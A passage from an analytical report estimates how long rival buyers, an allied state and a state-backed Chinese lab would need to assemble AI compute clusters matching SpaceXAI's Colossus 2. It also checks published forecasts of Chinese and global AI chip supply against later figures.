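The low estimates assume that the buyer finds an empty factory or warehouse in two months and then builds as fast as SpaceXAI did in Memphis, using rented generators. The high estimates assume that it spends six months on a site and permits and then builds a new campus. It also orders gas engines on the first day, and these arrive after two years and take three months to connect. At the largest size, the high estimate assumes small turbines that take three years to arrive and a campus that takes three years to build.

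A buyer that simply waited for a new grid connection would need 27 to 57 months for any of the three clusters.

Power determines the high totals for the two smaller clusters. If the engines arrived after one year instead of two, the smallest cluster would be ready 8 months sooner and the middle one 5 months sooner. Both would gain less than a year because construction would then take longest. For the largest cluster, power and construction take equally long in the high estimate, so speeding up only one would save no time. Faster chip deliveries wouldn't reduce any of the high totals.

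The low estimates depend on the rival finding a suitable building and generators, which few newcomers will manage. SpaceXAI itself took 14 months from its public launch to get Colossus 1 running.

The Emirates are a good test of the estimates for an allied state. Epoch AI's timeline for OpenAI's Stargate site there starts in June 2025. In June 2026, Epoch expected the site to have 250,000 H100e by 1 December, 18 months after the start, and 2 million by January 2028, 31 months after the start. Both times would be within the ranges above, although the second date is still a projection. These lead times exclude any wait for US permission to import the chips.

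### The same buyer with a powered building or a lease

A buyer that has a finished building and enough electricity only has to wait for chips. If it leases a running cluster, it doesn't have to wait for chips either.

| Cluster | Powered building, new chips | Lease |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 5–10 months | 3–6 months |
| 300,000 H100e | 8–13 months | 3–10 months |
| 1,475,000 H100e | 16–21 months | none available |

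The lease estimates for the smallest cluster assume the buyer leases both large blocks on offer for early 2027 and links them. For the middle cluster, the low estimate requires an owner willing to lease out a whole site, as SpaceX did with Colossus 1. The high estimate assumes a provider adds capacity as quickly as SpaceX did for Anthropic this year. Nobody has publicly offered to rent out a cluster the size of Colossus 2.

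For a buyer with a powered building, a bigger allocation of chips would help most. The estimate for the largest cluster assumes the buyer gets 5% of Nvidia's output. With 10%, the total lead time would fall from 16–21 months to about 10–15. A buyer that owned land with a power connection but no building would gain much less from extra chips, because a new building takes more than a year.

The powered building shortens the lowest estimate for the smallest cluster by only one month, because the chips still take four months. It mainly helps by removing the risk of waiting two years or more for electricity.

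### A Chinese lab with state backing

For a Chinese lab, the total lead time depends mostly on how many chips China gets each month and what share the lab receives. The table shows this supply in H100e per month. The last two columns count only chips suited to a large training run.

| Source | All chips | For training, before November 2026 | For training, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made | 92,000 | 24,000 | 24,000 |
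| Smuggled | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Licensed H200s | 30,000 | 30,000 | 0 |
| Newly rented abroad | 35,000 | 35,000 | 0 |
| Total | 197,000 | 129,000 | 64,000 |

The training columns exclude Huawei's chips with slow memory and all chips from smaller Chinese makers. They count the remaining Ascend chips at a little over half their rated speed, in line with Cunningham's estimate of their training performance.

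The rental figure is the least certain. It comes from spreading the 0.7–1 million H100e that Chinese firms were renting in early 2026 over the previous two years. Growth at one site suggests this is plausible. By Epoch AI's estimate, DayOne's Nusajaya site in Malaysia grew from 34,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 280,000 in January 2026, or about 19,000 a month, though Epoch doesn't name the site's users.

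November's changes cut total supply by a third but halved the supply suited to training, because they removed only Nvidia-class chips. The real loss was probably somewhat smaller, because most of the licensed H200s apparently never reached the mainland. If we count only those that did, training supply fell by about two-fifths. Some providers may also get licenses to rent to Chinese customers, which would reduce the loss further.

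In the low estimates below, the lab gets a quarter of the supply for training and already has a finished building with power, such as Z.AI's gigawatt site. In the high estimates, it gets a tenth and has to construct a building, which takes two years.

| Cluster | Before November 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 4–24 months | 7–24 months |
| 300,000 H100e | 10–26 months | 20–50 months |
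| 1,475,000 H100e | 4–10 years | 8–19 years |

The estimates for before November are generous because they treat rented chips abroad and chips in China as a single cluster. The time needed to get chips determines every total except the high estimates for the smallest cluster, where constructing the new building takes longer.

The multi-year totals assume that supply stays constant, which it won't. If Chinese production reached 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, which Epoch considers possible, a quarter of that output would be enough to match Colossus 2, even if the chips ran at half their rated speed. The lab would then wait about four years instead of eight.

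A much faster way for Beijing to shorten the wait would be to give one lab the H200s held in Hong Kong, if Chinese companies own them. It could also pool chips already in use. ChinaTalk counts about 650,000 Ascend 910Cs, which should train about as fast as 250,000 to 310,000 H100s, so combining most of them would nearly fill the middle cluster. Either plan would take chips from other Chinese companies, which is probably the main reason Beijing hasn't tried it.

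### The cost of arriving late

While a rival builds, the largest sites keep growing. If the record doubles every seven months, a cluster that matches today's record will later be smaller than the new one by this factor:

gap = 2^(months ÷ 7)

The next table compares this trend with a slower and a faster one. The slower one is growth in the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, which Epoch AI estimates at about 2.5 times a year. The faster one is the top of Epoch's range for growth at the largest site.

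| Time from now | 2.5 times a year | 3.3 times a year (doubling every 7 months) | 5.1 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.1 |
| 24 months | 6 | 11 | 26 |
| 36 months | 16 | 35 | 133 |

On the middle trend, by the time a rival with a powered building finished its copy of Colossus 2, the largest site would be 5 to 8 times bigger than that copy. If the rival started with no site, the largest site would be at least 10 times bigger.

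Ordering a bigger cluster doesn't help, because the rival can't get chips fast enough. On the same trend, the record is growing by about 150,000 H100e a month. A newcomer with 5% of Nvidia's output next year would receive about 120,000 a month, so it would fall further behind even if all its chips were running the day they arrived. China's entire remaining supply, including chips poorly suited to training, is about 132,000 a month.

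The trend probably overstates the gap over the next year or so. Epoch AI expects the largest site in January 2028 to be 2.5 times the size of Colossus 2, while the trend implies 3.6 times. Large sites also tend to open late.

The trend becomes hard to believe over three years or more. After 42 months, the record would be 64 times its present size, or about 94 million H100e at one site, which is roughly four years of Nvidia's current output.

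### When only today's model matters

This growth doesn't affect a rival that only wants to reproduce today's model, because training that model takes the same amount of computing however large other data centers become. A copy finished in 2028 would no longer be at the frontier, but it could do everything the original can do now.

For this rival, the important date is when training ends, so a smaller cluster that is ready sooner can be better. The table returns to the example of a three-month run on 500,000 H100e, which would take 15 months on the smallest reference cluster, 5 on the middle one and 1 on the largest. It adds that training time to the lead times:

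| Rival | 100,000 H100e | 300,000 H100e | 1,475,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| No site | 21–45 months | 15–35 months | 24–43 months |
| Powered building | 20–25 months | 13–18 months | 17–22 months |
| Lease | 18–21 months | 8–15 months | none available |
| Chinese lab, after November | 22–39 months | 25–55 months | 8–20 years |

The middle cluster is the fastest choice for every rival outside China. The Chinese lab would finish sooner with the smallest one, because the extra 200,000 H100e would take longer to arrive than they would save in training time. Any of these rivals could finish somewhat earlier by starting to train on the first chips while the rest arrived.

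An older model would take much less time. A run the size of Grok 4's would take about two and a half months on 100,000 H100e at 40% of peak speed. A rival with a lease could finish it in six to nine months, and the Chinese lab in about 10 to 27.

### How published forecasts have fared

Published estimates usually cover either one part of the lead time, such as power, or the total computing a country will have. Estimates of national computing are easier to check against what has happened since.

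Erich Grunewald, who studies chip export controls, forecast that China would acquire the equivalent of about 320,000 B300s in 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. That is about 800,000 H100 equivalents (375,000 to 1.5 million). He expected licensed H200s to supply about 60% of the total and Huawei about 25%, with the rest smuggled or made illegally abroad.

The mix turned out very differently. Chinese companies will make about 1.1 million H100e this year, and smugglers will add 480,000 if they keep up their 2025 pace. Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to October came to about 89,000 H200s, and earlier deliveries were negligible. On these figures, China will acquire nearly 1.7 million H100e, twice Grunewald's central estimate, and licensed chips will make up about 5% of the total. Even if all the H200s in Hong Kong count as acquired, the licensed share is less than a third.

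Grunewald overestimated imports because China refused most of the chips that the US had approved. He expected about 200,000 H100e from Huawei, much less than the 880,000 that Epoch now estimates.

Others underestimated Huawei too. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an Institute for Progress forecast that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, or 155,000 to 400,000 H100e. Epoch's estimate is more than twice the top of that range. If the Institute for Progress left out chips with ordinary memory, that would explain most of the difference, because they make up nearly half of Epoch's estimate.

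McGuire used assumptions that he called "very aggressive." He assumed that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026 and calculated that they would equal about 4% of Nvidia's computing power. Epoch AI expects 1.5 million chips and just under 4%. McGuire's figure for 2027 is 2%, even with 4 million Huawei chips. The share is likely to fall because Epoch expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as powerful as Huawei's next year, a wider gap than now.

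Forecasts that count chips make China look much stronger than those that measure computing power. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology research firm, expects Chinese companies to ship 2.1 million high-end accelerators in 2026, about 13% of the world total. Measured by computing power, Chinese companies' output is less than 5% of Nvidia's alone.

In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman predicted that China would remain at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade. They noted that developers had trained more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western chips, and they expected developers to keep preferring those chips when available. Their prediction has held so far, despite Meituan's large training run on Chinese chips.

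The most ambitious forecast came with AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In its compute forecast, Romeo Dean expected the world's AI computing to grow 2.25 times a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. That implies about 19 million at the end of 2025, close to the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counts as sold by then. It also implies about 43 million at the end of 2026, which is too low, because Nvidia's output this year would bring the total to that level by itself, and Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped another 2 million H100e of Google's TPUs in the third quarter.

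The scenario put China's share of the world's AI computing at about 12% in mid-2026. At the start of the year, ChinaTalk's estimates implied 9% without rented chips and 14% with them, so 12% was about right. China's share has probably fallen since. Adding this year's supply to the chips already in China gives about 3.5 million H100e, or at most 8% of the world total.

AI 2027 was wrong about how China would use its chips. In its scenario, Beijing merges the research of China's leading AI companies and sends more than 80% of new chips to a single giant site, but nobody has reported anything on that scale. The scenario still shows how much state backing could matter. If one lab had a building ready and received 80% of the supply for training that remains after November, it could fill the middle cluster in about 7 months and match today's Colossus 2 in about two and a half years.
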